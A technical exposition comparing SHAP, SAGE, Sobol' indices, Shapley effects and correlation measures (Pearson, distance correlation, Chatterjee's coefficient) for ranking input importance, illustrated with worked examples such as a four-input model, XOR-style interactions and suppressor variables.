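A SAGE value is also the average of SHAP values that explain each case's loss instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues used such values to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They simulated three years of use and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms shifted clearly when the labels were swapped. They also used the method to find a previously unnoticed temporary fault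 in the hospital's records.

Explaining the loss case by case takes many model evaluations. Covert and colleagues instead sample cases and feature orders together and average as they go, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer evaluations for the same values. Their program estimates the uncertainty of each value and stops when that uncertainty is small enough. They define SAGE with the conditional rule but in practice draw absent features by the marginal rule. As with marginal SHAP, a feature the model ignores then gets a value of zero, but two perfectly correlated features may no longer get equal values.

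A feature's Pearson correlation with the target also fits this framework. As Covert and colleagues point out, its square is the share of variance that a linear model explains using that feature alone, so it compares knowing one feature with knowing nothing. In ablation, the analyst instead starts with all the features, retrains the model without one, and records how much accuracy falls. If two features are copies of each other, ablation gives both an importance of zero, because either can replace the other. SAGE averages over these two extremes and all the cases between them, in which only some of the other features are known.

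The averaging made only a small difference on some datasets. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and measured the correlation between a subset's total importance and the retrained model's performance. They compared SAGE with several methods, including one that trains a separate model on each feature alone. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.967 for the single-feature models. On breast cancer data, the single-feature models did slightly better, at 0.872 against 0.861. Those models could be non-linear, so these results are only weak evidence about Pearson correlation, but they suggest that interactions were not decisive in these datasets.

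### From one change to the whole distribution

SHAP, SAGE and the older variance-based measures all use Shapley's formula or something close to it, but they differ in the quantity they divide among the inputs. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) arrange the value functions for the prediction in a hierarchy from local to global. The main levels are as follows, where $x'$ is a reference input.

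| Level | Value function $v(S)$ | What the Shapley values divide |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})-f(x')$ | The change in output between two inputs |
| "Glocal" | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ or $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ | One prediction's distance from the average |
| "Glocal", squared | $\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)^2$ | The square of that distance |
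| Global | $\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)$ | The variance of the output |

Averaging the local function over many reference inputs gives the marginal rule, and averaging the squared function over all cases gives the global one. Borgonovo and colleagues call the middle levels "glocal" because they explain one case but depend on the distribution of the data. An insurer might find that the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium differ from those that matter most across its portfolio.

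At the local end, the hierarchy connects SHAP to derivatives. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if the model is differentiable and the change in the inputs shrinks to zero, a feature's baseline Shapley value divided by the change in that feature tends to the partial derivative. The four-input model shows how. Starting from the point $(1,2,2,1)$, raise every input by $\delta$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is $(2+\delta)^2-2^2=4\delta+\delta^2$. Raising $x_3$ alone adds $\delta$, and $x_3$ also gets half of the interaction $\delta^2$. Dividing by $\delta$ gives

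$$4+\delta\quad\text{for }x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\quad\text{for }x_3,$$

which tend to the derivatives 4 and 1. When $\delta=1$ the ratios are 5 and 1.5, and when $\delta=0.1$ they are 4.1 and 1.05.

An ordinary SHAP value compares the case with the whole dataset, so someone who wants to know which small adjustment would change the output most needs the derivatives instead. At $(1,2,2,1)$, for example, $x_3$ and $x_4$ both have a SHAP value of 1, but their derivatives are 1 and 2.

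Averaging the absolute values or squares of derivatives over the data also gives a global ranking. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, researchers working on computer simulations and on neural networks developed these averages independently. For the four-input model, the mean squared derivatives are 1, 4, 1 and 1, so $x_3$ ties with $x_1$, whereas mean absolute SHAP ranks $x_3$ well below $x_1$. Derivatives also depend on the units of the input. Recording a height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its derivative by 100, so the inputs need a common scale before ranking. Changing the units does not affect SHAP values.

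An average derivative can hide a regional effect, just as mean absolute SHAP can hide a rare one. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, suggest computing a whole family of averages:

$$M_\alpha=\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(j)})\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

$M_\alpha$ is the plain average when $\alpha=1$ and the root mean square when $\alpha=2$, and it approaches the largest derivative in the data as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose one input has a derivative of 10 in 1% of cases and 0 elsewhere, while another has a derivative of 0.5 everywhere. At $\alpha=1$, $M_\alpha$ is 0.1 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. At $\alpha=2$, the values are 1 and 0.5, so the order reverses. If $M_\alpha$ rises steeply with $\alpha$, the input matters mainly in some region.

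The same idea works for SHAP values. The root mean square of the SHAP values is 0.99 for the rare yes-or-no input and 0.20 for the common one, although the two inputs have almost equal mean absolute SHAP values. Which average to use depends on whether a large effect on a few people should count for more than a small effect on everyone.

### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

At the global end of the hierarchy, the quantity to divide is the variance of the output. The standard tools for this are the Sobol' indices. The first-order index is the share of variance that an input explains alone, and the total index is the share that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known:

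$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},$$

where $X_{-i}$ denotes all inputs except $X_i$. The first-order index is never smaller than the squared Pearson correlation between the input and the prediction. The two are equal when the average prediction at each value of $X_i$ follows a straight line.

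If the inputs are independent, any model with finite variance splits into an average, one piece for each input and one piece for each interaction, all uncorrelated with each other. For the four-input model, the split is

$$f(x)=1+x_1+(x_2^2-1)+x_3x_4.$$

The three varying pieces have variances of 1, 2 and 1, which add up to the output variance of 4. Because $x_4$ averages zero, knowing only $x_3$ does not change the expected output, and the first-order index of $x_3$ is 0. If every other input is known, the remaining variance is $x_4^2$, which averages 1, so the total index of $x_3$ is 1/4.

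The first-order index leaves out the interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the total index counts it in full for both inputs. The Shapley effect is the Shapley value for $v(S)=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])$ divided by the output variance, and it assigns half of the interaction to each input.

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
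| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Art Owen derived this measure for independent inputs in 2014. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate his result. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the piece that belongs to a set of inputs $u$, the unnormalised Shapley effect of input $i$ is

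$$\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

The first-order index includes only the term in which $u$ contains $i$ alone, and the total index includes all the terms but does not divide by $|u|$. No term is negative, so the Shapley effect lies between the two. The name "Shapley effect" comes from *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, a 2016 paper by Song and others.

Real models show the same pattern. In the material-strength simulation that Francom and Nachtsheim studied, the sixth of ten inputs alone explained about 70% of the output variance. Its interactions with the third and seventh inputs explained about 6% and 3%. Ignoring smaller terms, the sixth input has a first-order index of 0.70, a Shapley effect of 0.745 and a total index of 0.79. Francom and Nachtsheim also computed a delta index, which measures how much fixing an input shifts the output's whole distribution, not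 just its variance. By that measure, the seventh input ranked second, ahead of the third, so the order of the leading inputs can depend on whether sensitivity is measured by variance.

Which index to use depends on the purpose. With independent inputs, the first-order index shows which single input would most reduce the output's variance if measured exactly. An input can be held constant if its total index is zero. A first-order index of zero isn't enough, since $x_3$ has one and still affects the output. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that the first-order indices can add up to less than the whole variance and the total indices to more. Shapley effects are better suited to dividing 100% of the variance among the inputs.

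Mean squared derivatives provide a check on the total indices with little computation. For standard normal inputs, the mean squared derivative is at least as large as the numerator of the total index. In the four-input model, the numerators are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the bounds are 1, 4, 1 and 1. Francom and Nachtsheim needed only 200 runs to compute such bounds for their simulation. The bound for the leading input was 1.6, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1, but the bounds correctly showed that two other inputs had no effect.

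The variances of the features' SHAP values do not always add up to the variance of the model's output, so they can't be read as variance shares. In the four-input model, they are 1, 2, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 3.5, but the output variance is 4. SHAP gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ half of their interaction each, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The two features therefore have identical SHAP values, and the missing 0.5 is twice the covariance between them.

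The covariance between a feature's SHAP values and the predictions gives the right answer. For $x_3$, it is the covariance of $x_3x_4/2$ with $f$, which is 0.5, or 0.125 of the output variance. The general reason is that the covariance between $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$ and $f(X)$ equals the variance of $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$. Taking covariances with the prediction therefore turns the value function of conditional SHAP into that of the Shapley effects, coalition by coalition:

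$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_i(X),f(X)\bigr)=\mathrm{Sh}_i\cdot\mathrm{Var}(f(X)),$$

where $\mathrm{Sh}_i$ is the Shapley effect. An analyst who already has accurate conditional SHAP values for a representative sample can use this formula to get Shapley effects without running the network again. For someone starting from nothing, *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduces the cost for $k$ inputs from the order of $k!\cdot k$ to $2^k$. For ten inputs, that is a reduction from about 36 million to 1,024.

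Like mean absolute SHAP, Shapley effects describe a model's predictions, not their accuracy. In the badly trained network $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, both inputs have a Shapley effect of 0.5, although $x_2$ only adds error. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE with squared error gives the same values as dividing the output variance among the inputs if the target is the prediction itself, or if the model predicts the average target for each combination of input values.

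### Dividing the variance among dependent inputs

When inputs depend on each other, the model no longer splits into uncorrelated pieces, and Sobol' indices become hard to interpret. For example, the model $f(x)=x_1$ ignores the input $x_2$. If the correlation between the two inputs is 0.8, the indices are as follows.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (used) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
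| $x_2$ (ignored) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

The first-order indices now add up to more than 1 and the total indices to less than 1, the reverse of what happens with independent inputs. In this example, each Shapley effect still lies between the two indices, but the total index is now the lower bound and the first-order index the upper bound. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) confirms that the usual bounds can fail when inputs are dependent.

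Shapley effects still add up to 1 when the inputs are dependent because, as with SHAP values, the steps in every order add up to the total, here the full variance of the output. Dependence also can't make a step negative, since an additional input never reduces the variance that the best prediction explains.

Other researchers had tried to make the split into pieces work for dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur object that the resulting importance can be negative. An unused input, with an importance of zero, would then rank above one that the model uses. The method's conditions also exclude correlated normal inputs, which are among the most common cases.

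Owen and Prieur show that two inputs that determine each other exactly always have equal Shapley effects. This is reasonable for describing information, but the ranking can mislead someone choosing inputs for a smaller model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies that together explain 70% of the variance, and an independent input $x_3$ explains the other 30%. The Shapley effects are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Keeping the top two inputs preserves 70% of the variance, while keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ preserves all of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen to show more generally that a score can satisfy Shapley's axioms and still be unsuitable for selecting features.

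A more common objection is that the ignored input receives 0.32 in the table. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this "Shapley's joke". Like conditional SHAP, Shapley effects give credit to an ignored input because they use the conditional rule. An analyst therefore can't rely on a small Shapley effect to identify inputs that a simulation does not need.

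Herin and colleagues propose proportional marginal effects instead. These also divide the output variance into non-negative shares that add up to 1, but they do not weight all orders equally. The weights favour inputs in proportion to the variance that would remain if everything else were known. With two inputs, the share of each is simply

$$\mathrm{PME}_i=\frac{T_i}{T_1+T_2}.$$

For $f(x)=x_1$ the total indices are 0.36 and 0, so the shares are 1 and 0. Herin and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, an input gets a share of zero if the model's output can be computed without it and a positive share otherwise, provided that no input is an exact function of the others.

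The two measures also differ for inputs that the model does use. One of Herin and colleagues' examples is $f(x)=x_1+\beta x_2+x_3$, where the inputs are normal with variance 1 and only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated. With $\beta=3$ and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give these shares.

| Input | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0.52 | 0.85 |
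| $x_3$ | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The Shapley effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are similar because each input provides most of the information that the other does. The proportional effects follow the coefficients more closely. Herin and colleagues recommend computing both. If an input has a clear Shapley effect and a proportional effect of zero, it is unnecessary to the model but carries information about the inputs the model uses.

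Proportional effects are harder to estimate reliably when inputs are almost copies of each other. If the correlation in the two-input example is 0.99, the total index of $x_1$ falls to about 0.02, even though the model uses only $x_1$. An error of 0.01 in the estimated total index of $x_2$ would then wrongly assign $x_2$ a third of the variance.

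## Why SHAP needs no linearity assumption, and what Pearson correlation misses

Pearson correlation can miss any relation that does not follow a straight line, whereas SHAP does not fit a line or curve to the inputs. Each term in its formula is a difference between two averages of the model's output, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, so the calculation works whether the output rises steadily, jumps or turns around. It requires only that the model return a number for every input and that the averages be finite.

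Suppose an alarm sounds (returns 1) when a standard normal reading is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise stays silent (returns 0). It sounds for about 32% of readings, so the base value is 0.32. With a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the base value, which is 0.68 when the alarm sounds and −0.32 when it doesn't. The Pearson correlation between the reading and the alarm is zero, because high and low readings trigger it equally often.

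A linearity assumption can still enter through the model. A linear regression on plenty of data from the four-input example, $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$, gives the model $1+x_1$, whose SHAP values for $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are zero. SHAP reveals a curve only if the model has learned it. Biccari and colleagues prove that if two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the data, their conditional SHAP values never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. A network that fits a curved relation closely throughout the data therefore has nearly the right conditional SHAP values for it. For marginal SHAP values, the network must also be accurate on unrealistic inputs.

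### What is additive in SHAP

The explanation that Lundberg and Lee call additive is a constant plus one number for each feature present. It is linear in the presence of the features, not in their values, so neither the "additive" in SHAP's name nor the linear regression inside Kernel SHAP implies a linear model. The explanation gives the change in the explained output when $x_2=3$ becomes known, but not the change when $x_2$ moves from 3 to 4. The program computes a new set of $\phi_i$ for each case. In the four-input model, the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0 when $x_2=1$, 3 when $x_2=2$ and 8 when $x_2=3$, whereas a linear effect would rise by the same amount at each step.

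Shapley's additivity property also makes SHAP values linear in the model, as Biccari and colleagues note. If an analyst averages the predictions of ten networks, the SHAP values of the averaged prediction are the averages of the ten networks' SHAP values, as long as all of them use the same background data. This holds however nonlinear the individual networks are.

SHAP can be applied to models that aren't additive, but it loses information about their interactions. At the point $(1,2,2,1)$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ both have a SHAP value of 1, and these values don't show that $x_1$ acts alone while $x_3$ acts only in combination with $x_4$. *InstaSHAP* proves that SHAP values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if those models contain no interactions. As a practical check, it suggests training an additive model on the same data and comparing its accuracy with the network's. For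 the four-input example, the best additive model is $x_1+x_2^2$, which accounts for three-quarters of the output variance. The missing quarter indicates an interaction that the SHAP values don't show.

### Where linearity comes back

Linearity comes back when an analyst replaces the absent features with their means, a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee list among their "optional assumptions":

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

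The two sides are equal if $f$ is linear. They differ for $x_2^2$, because the average of the square is 1 and the square of the average is 0. The results at the point $(1,2,1,-1)$, where the prediction is 4, are as follows.

| Absent features | Base value | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the data | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Replaced with their means | 0 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

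Both rows add up to the prediction, so you can't detect the error by checking the total. The product $x_3x_4$ causes no error because the average of a product of independent inputs is the product of their averages. Someone who shrinks the background data to a single average row to save time makes this linearity assumption, perhaps without noticing.

Deep SHAP makes a similar assumption about each component of the network. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP avoid both assumptions if the background data contain enough real rows.

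### Linear models, where the two measures agree

For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$ with independent inputs, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

When feature $i$ joins, $w_ix_i$ takes the place of $w_i\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ and everything else stays the same. As Aas and colleagues show in their proof, the change does not depend on $S$, so averaging over coalitions leaves it as it is:

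$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee call this result Linear SHAP. The 2017 paper prints the base value as $b$, but it should be $b+\sum_j w_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$, the average prediction. For $f(x)=2x$ with an average input of 3, the prediction at $x=5$ is 10 and the SHAP value is 4. The base value must be the difference, 6, but the printed formula gives 0.

Correlation follows from the same coefficients. If the inputs are independent with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the correlation between input $i$ and the prediction is $r_i=w_i\sigma_i/\sigma_f$. The variance of $\phi_i$ is $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, so

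$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}=r_i^2 .$$

Chen and colleagues use the linear model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with standard normal inputs. At the point $(1,1,1)$ the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. Over the input distribution, the variances of the SHAP values are 1, 4 and 9, and the output variance is 14. The squared correlations between each input and the output are therefore 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, or about 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64.

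Other measures also coincide when the model is linear and the inputs are independent. Owen and Prieur find that the unnormalised Shapley effect of input $i$ is then $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the $R^2$ of a regression on any subset of the inputs equals the share of variance that the subset explains. In this case, an analyst who already has the correlations would learn nothing more about variance shares from SHAP.

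The usual SHAP ranking can differ from the correlation ranking even when the model is linear and its inputs are independent, because it averages absolute SHAP values instead of their squares. Suppose $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1. The correlations are 0.67 for $x_1$ and 0.74 for $x_2$, but the mean absolute SHAP values are 1 and 0.88. More of the normal input's variance comes from rare large values, which count for more when squared. If all the inputs have distributions of the same shape, the two rankings agree.

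### The four-input example

In the four-input model, SHAP gives each input its own effect plus half of any interaction with another input. The results compare with the correlations as follows.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with $f$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value | $x_1$ | $x_2^2-1$ | $x_3x_4/2$ | $x_3x_4/2$ |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

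Correlation ranks $x_1$ first and doesn't show that the other inputs matter, while SHAP ranks $x_2$ first and assigns some importance to all four inputs. The correlation of 0.5 for $x_1$ is accurate, since its square is exactly the share of the variance due to $x_1$, but correlation misses the remaining 75% of the variance.

Spearman correlation is also zero for the last three inputs. Reversing the sign of $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of $x_3$ and $x_4$ together. For every case with a high value of one of these inputs, there is therefore an equally likely case with a low value and the same output, so any measure of an overall upward or downward trend is zero. A linear regression on all four inputs has an $R^2$ of only 0.25. An analyst can tell from this that correlation has missed something, but not which input is responsible.

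The zero correlation for $x_2$ depends on where the data lie. If $x_2$ had a mean of 2 instead of 0, most cases would be on the rising side of the parabola, and its correlation with the output would be 0.89. SHAP values would also change, because the average of $x_2^2$ would be 5, but they follow the parabola in both populations.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, show the same failure in simulated data. Their output is a weighted sum of squares of independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. They fitted a straight line predicting the output from one input in each of 100 samples of 1,000 cases. The estimated $R^2$ was 0.0043, although the weights imply that this input accounts for 30% of the output's variance.

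For independent inputs, there is an exact relation between correlation and SHAP:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,f(X))=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,\phi_i(X)).$$

It holds because the effects of the other inputs, and all interactions, are uncorrelated with $X_i$. The best straight line therefore has the same slope whether we plot predictions or SHAP values against $x_i$. Correlation is this slope rescaled by the standard deviations of the input and the prediction, so it doesn't capture anything else in the SHAP dependence plot. For $x_1$ the dependence plot is a straight line, so correlation misses nothing. For $x_2$ the plot is a parabola and for $x_3$ it is a fan of points, and the best straight line through each is flat. When an input has a large mean absolute SHAP value but a correlation near zero, the dependence plot shows which of these patterns is the cause.

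### Measures of association for curved relations

An analyst can keep the simplicity of correlation and drop the straight line. Squaring $x_2$ first, for example, raises its correlation with the output from 0 to 0.71. This requires guessing the right transformation, but there is a formula for the best possible result. Bickel (2022), in *Measures of independence and functional dependence*, shows that the highest squared correlation between $Y$ and any function of $X$ is

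$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is the first-order Sobol' index. In the four-input example, that index is 0 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, so no transformation of either input alone will produce a correlation.

Other measures are zero only if the input and output are independent, so in principle they can detect dependence of any shape. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced one such measure, distance correlation, which compares pairs of cases.

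1. Compute the distance between every pair of input values, and between every pair of output values.
2. From each distance, subtract the averages of its row and its column in the table of distances, and add back the overall average.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products.
4. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1, as Pearson correlation does with covariance, and take the square root.

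If cases with similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, the products are mostly positive, even when the output falls and then rises. In simulations by Székely and colleagues, a test based on this idea detected non-monotone dependence better than the standard tests, and performed nearly as well on normally distributed data.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output, usually in bits. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposes a measure that is almost as simple as Spearman correlation. The analyst sorts the $n$ cases by the input, replaces each output with its rank $r_j$, and compares neighbours:

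$$\xi_n=1-\frac{3\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}|r_{j+1}-r_j|}{n^2-1}.$$

If the output is a smooth function of the input, neighbours have similar ranks and the sum of their rank differences is small. If the two are unrelated, neighbouring ranks differ by about $n/3$ on average and the coefficient is close to zero. In large samples, the coefficient approaches 1 only if the input determines the output. It stays lower in small samples. With 20 cases, for example, a perfect increasing relation gives 0.86. *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* (2026) describes a family of measures with the same limits, 0 if the input and output are independent and 1 if the input completely determines the output.

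Distance correlation, mutual information and Chatterjee's coefficient all detect a U-shape. If the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is its square, the Pearson correlation is 0, the distance correlation is 0.56 and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Chatterjee's coefficient approaches 1 as the sample grows, and it is the only one of these values that shows that the input fully determines the output.

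Chatterjee's coefficient also has a direction, because it measures how closely the output follows a function of the input, not the reverse. He applied it to Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of 700 sweet peas. The Pearson correlation between the pea diameters of mother and daughter plants is about 0.35. Chatterjee's coefficient was 0.11 for determining the daughter's diameter from the mother's, but 0.92 for the reverse. Each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, which Chatterjee attributes to a quirk of data collection or recording. The coefficient detected a strong but non-biological relation that earlier analysts had apparently overlooked.

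This generality makes Chatterjee's coefficient less sensitive to simple relations. *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (Chatterjee, 2022) reports that the weakest dependence it can detect shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard tests. Detecting a dependence half as strong therefore takes 16 times as many cases with his coefficient, compared with four times as many for a standard test.

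This matters for $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the four-input example. The average output does not depend on $x_3$, but the output's variance given $x_3$ is $3+x_3^2$, so the output and $x_3$ are dependent and all three measures are above zero in principle. By a rough calculation, though, Chatterjee's coefficient for $x_3$ is below 0.01, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02 that chance alone produces with 1,000 cases. In practice, Chatterjee's coefficient would detect $x_2$ but miss the interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$.

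### Inputs that matter only together

Some interactions do not show up in any measure that compares the output with one input at a time. Let $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is −1 or 1 with equal probability whether $x_1$ is 1 or −1, so it is independent of $x_1$ and, by symmetry, of $x_2$. Pearson correlation, distance correlation, mutual information and Chatterjee's coefficient are therefore all zero for both inputs, and collecting more data would not change this.

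SHAP detects both inputs because it also adds each one to a coalition that contains the other. The base value is 0, and knowing one input leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing both gives $f(x)$. The SHAP value of each input is

$$\phi=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{2},$$

which is 0.5 or −0.5 in every case. These values do not show that neither input has any effect alone. The additive-model check from *InstaSHAP* does, since an additive model would explain none of the variance.

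Fryer and colleagues ran an equivalent test on 10,000 simulated cases. Each case had two inputs, coded as 0 or 1, and an output of 1 if exactly one input was 1. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and it learned to predict the output perfectly.

| Measure | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or distance correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gain of a model with this input alone | 0 | 0 |
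| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |
| Distance correlation, divided by Shapley's formula | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The built-in measure assigned all the importance to an arbitrary one of two equally necessary inputs. The fourth row shows that pairwise measures fail because they consider the inputs one at a time. Fryer and colleagues used the distance correlation between the output and each subset of inputs as the value function, then divided it among the inputs with Shapley's formula. The pair scores 0.53 and each input alone scores 0, so each gets half of 0.53. This method needs no trained model, but adding an input to a subset can lower the distance correlation, so a relevant input's share may be zero or negative.

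Chatterjee's survey gives a more elaborate example, in which four inputs are each independent of the output but together determine it. With 100 observations, his coefficient averaged 0.002 for one input and 0.313 for all four together, and the joint test nearly always detected the dependence. With 1,000 observations, the joint coefficient averaged 0.581, still far below its limit of 1, so its size is a poor measure of the strength of a relation involving several inputs.

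Testing all subsets is slow when there are many inputs, so the survey also describes a stepwise method called FOCI. It picks the input with the strongest association, then repeatedly adds the input that increases the association most, and stops when no input increases it. For the product $x_1x_2$, both inputs have a true association of zero at the first step, so chance determines whether the method picks either one. Once it has picked one, the other explains all the remaining variation in the output.

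### What correlation keeps

The sign of a correlation shows whether the output tends to rise or fall with the input, but mean absolute SHAP has no sign. To recover a trend, an analyst has to correlate each feature with its own SHAP values or look at the colours in a beeswarm plot. The nonlinear measures of association have no sign either. *The BP Dependency Function* (2022) defends this choice by arguing that "direction" has no clear meaning for a complex relation. That is true of $x_2$, whose effect changes direction at zero. But for an input such as a drug dose that only ever raises the output, the sign may be the first thing a reader wants to know.

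Statistics packages also include standard significance tests for correlation, but these are less reliable when relations are curved, because the usual formula for the error of $r$ assumes that the input and output are independent. In the four-input example, the correlation between $x_2$ and the output varies about 1.7 times as much from sample to sample as the formula predicts. A test at the 5% level would therefore find a significant correlation in about a quarter of large samples. This would correctly indicate that the two are related, but the sign of the correlation would be meaningless, because positive and negative signs are equally likely.

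Significance tests for SHAP are newer and harder than those for correlation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) states that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on mean absolute SHAP when the aim is to learn about the target. The paper defines SHAP values for the true average target at each input, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, which a trained model only estimates. Computing SHAP values from a trained model and averaging them carries over the model's errors. The resulting bias is negligible only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, which flexible models can't achieve.

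Taking absolute values adds another difficulty, because the absolute value function has a kink at zero, where the SHAP values of unimportant features lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the absolute value with a smooth function that approaches it as the sample grows, and add terms that correct for the model's errors. They prove that the resulting estimates give valid confidence intervals. The proof requires that mixing the features of two cases produces combinations that could occur, so it does not cover inputs that determine each other.

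Testing is easier if you only want to know about one trained network. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* points out that, once the model is fixed, the SHAP values of independent test cases are independent draws, so standard tests apply. These tests don't account for the uncertainty from training.

Finally, a correlation with the target needs no model, so an analyst with 50 field measurements can compute one and attach a confidence interval. A neural network trained on 50 cases may learn mostly noise, and its SHAP values would then accurately describe that noise. SHAP's advantage on curved relations and interactions therefore depends on how well the network has learned them, which the analyst can check by measuring the network's accuracy on cases outside the training data.

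## Correlated inputs: what the model uses and what is associated with the target

SHAP and Pearson correlation disagree on independent inputs because of curved effects and interactions, but on correlated inputs they can disagree even for a linear model. An input that the model ignores can be correlated with the target because it is related to an input the model uses. Conversely, a suppressor can have nonzero SHAP values because the model uses it to improve predictions, even though it is uncorrelated with the target.

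| Input | Correlation with the target | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored by the model but correlated with a useful input | Not zero | Zero | Not zero |
| Suppressor | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |

### An input that cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a suppressor in brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Suppose the target $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise $d$ is standard normal. The two inputs are

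$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right class 84% of the time, while guessing from $x_2$ alone is no better than chance. But $x_1-x_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so the best model subtracts $x_2$ and weights it as heavily as $x_1$.

The second input helps because it is informative once $x_1$ is known. If $x_1=0.5$, then $x_2=-0.5$ means that $y=1$, and $x_2=1.5$ means that $y=-1$. If $x_1$ is unknown, either value of $x_2$ leaves the two classes equally likely.

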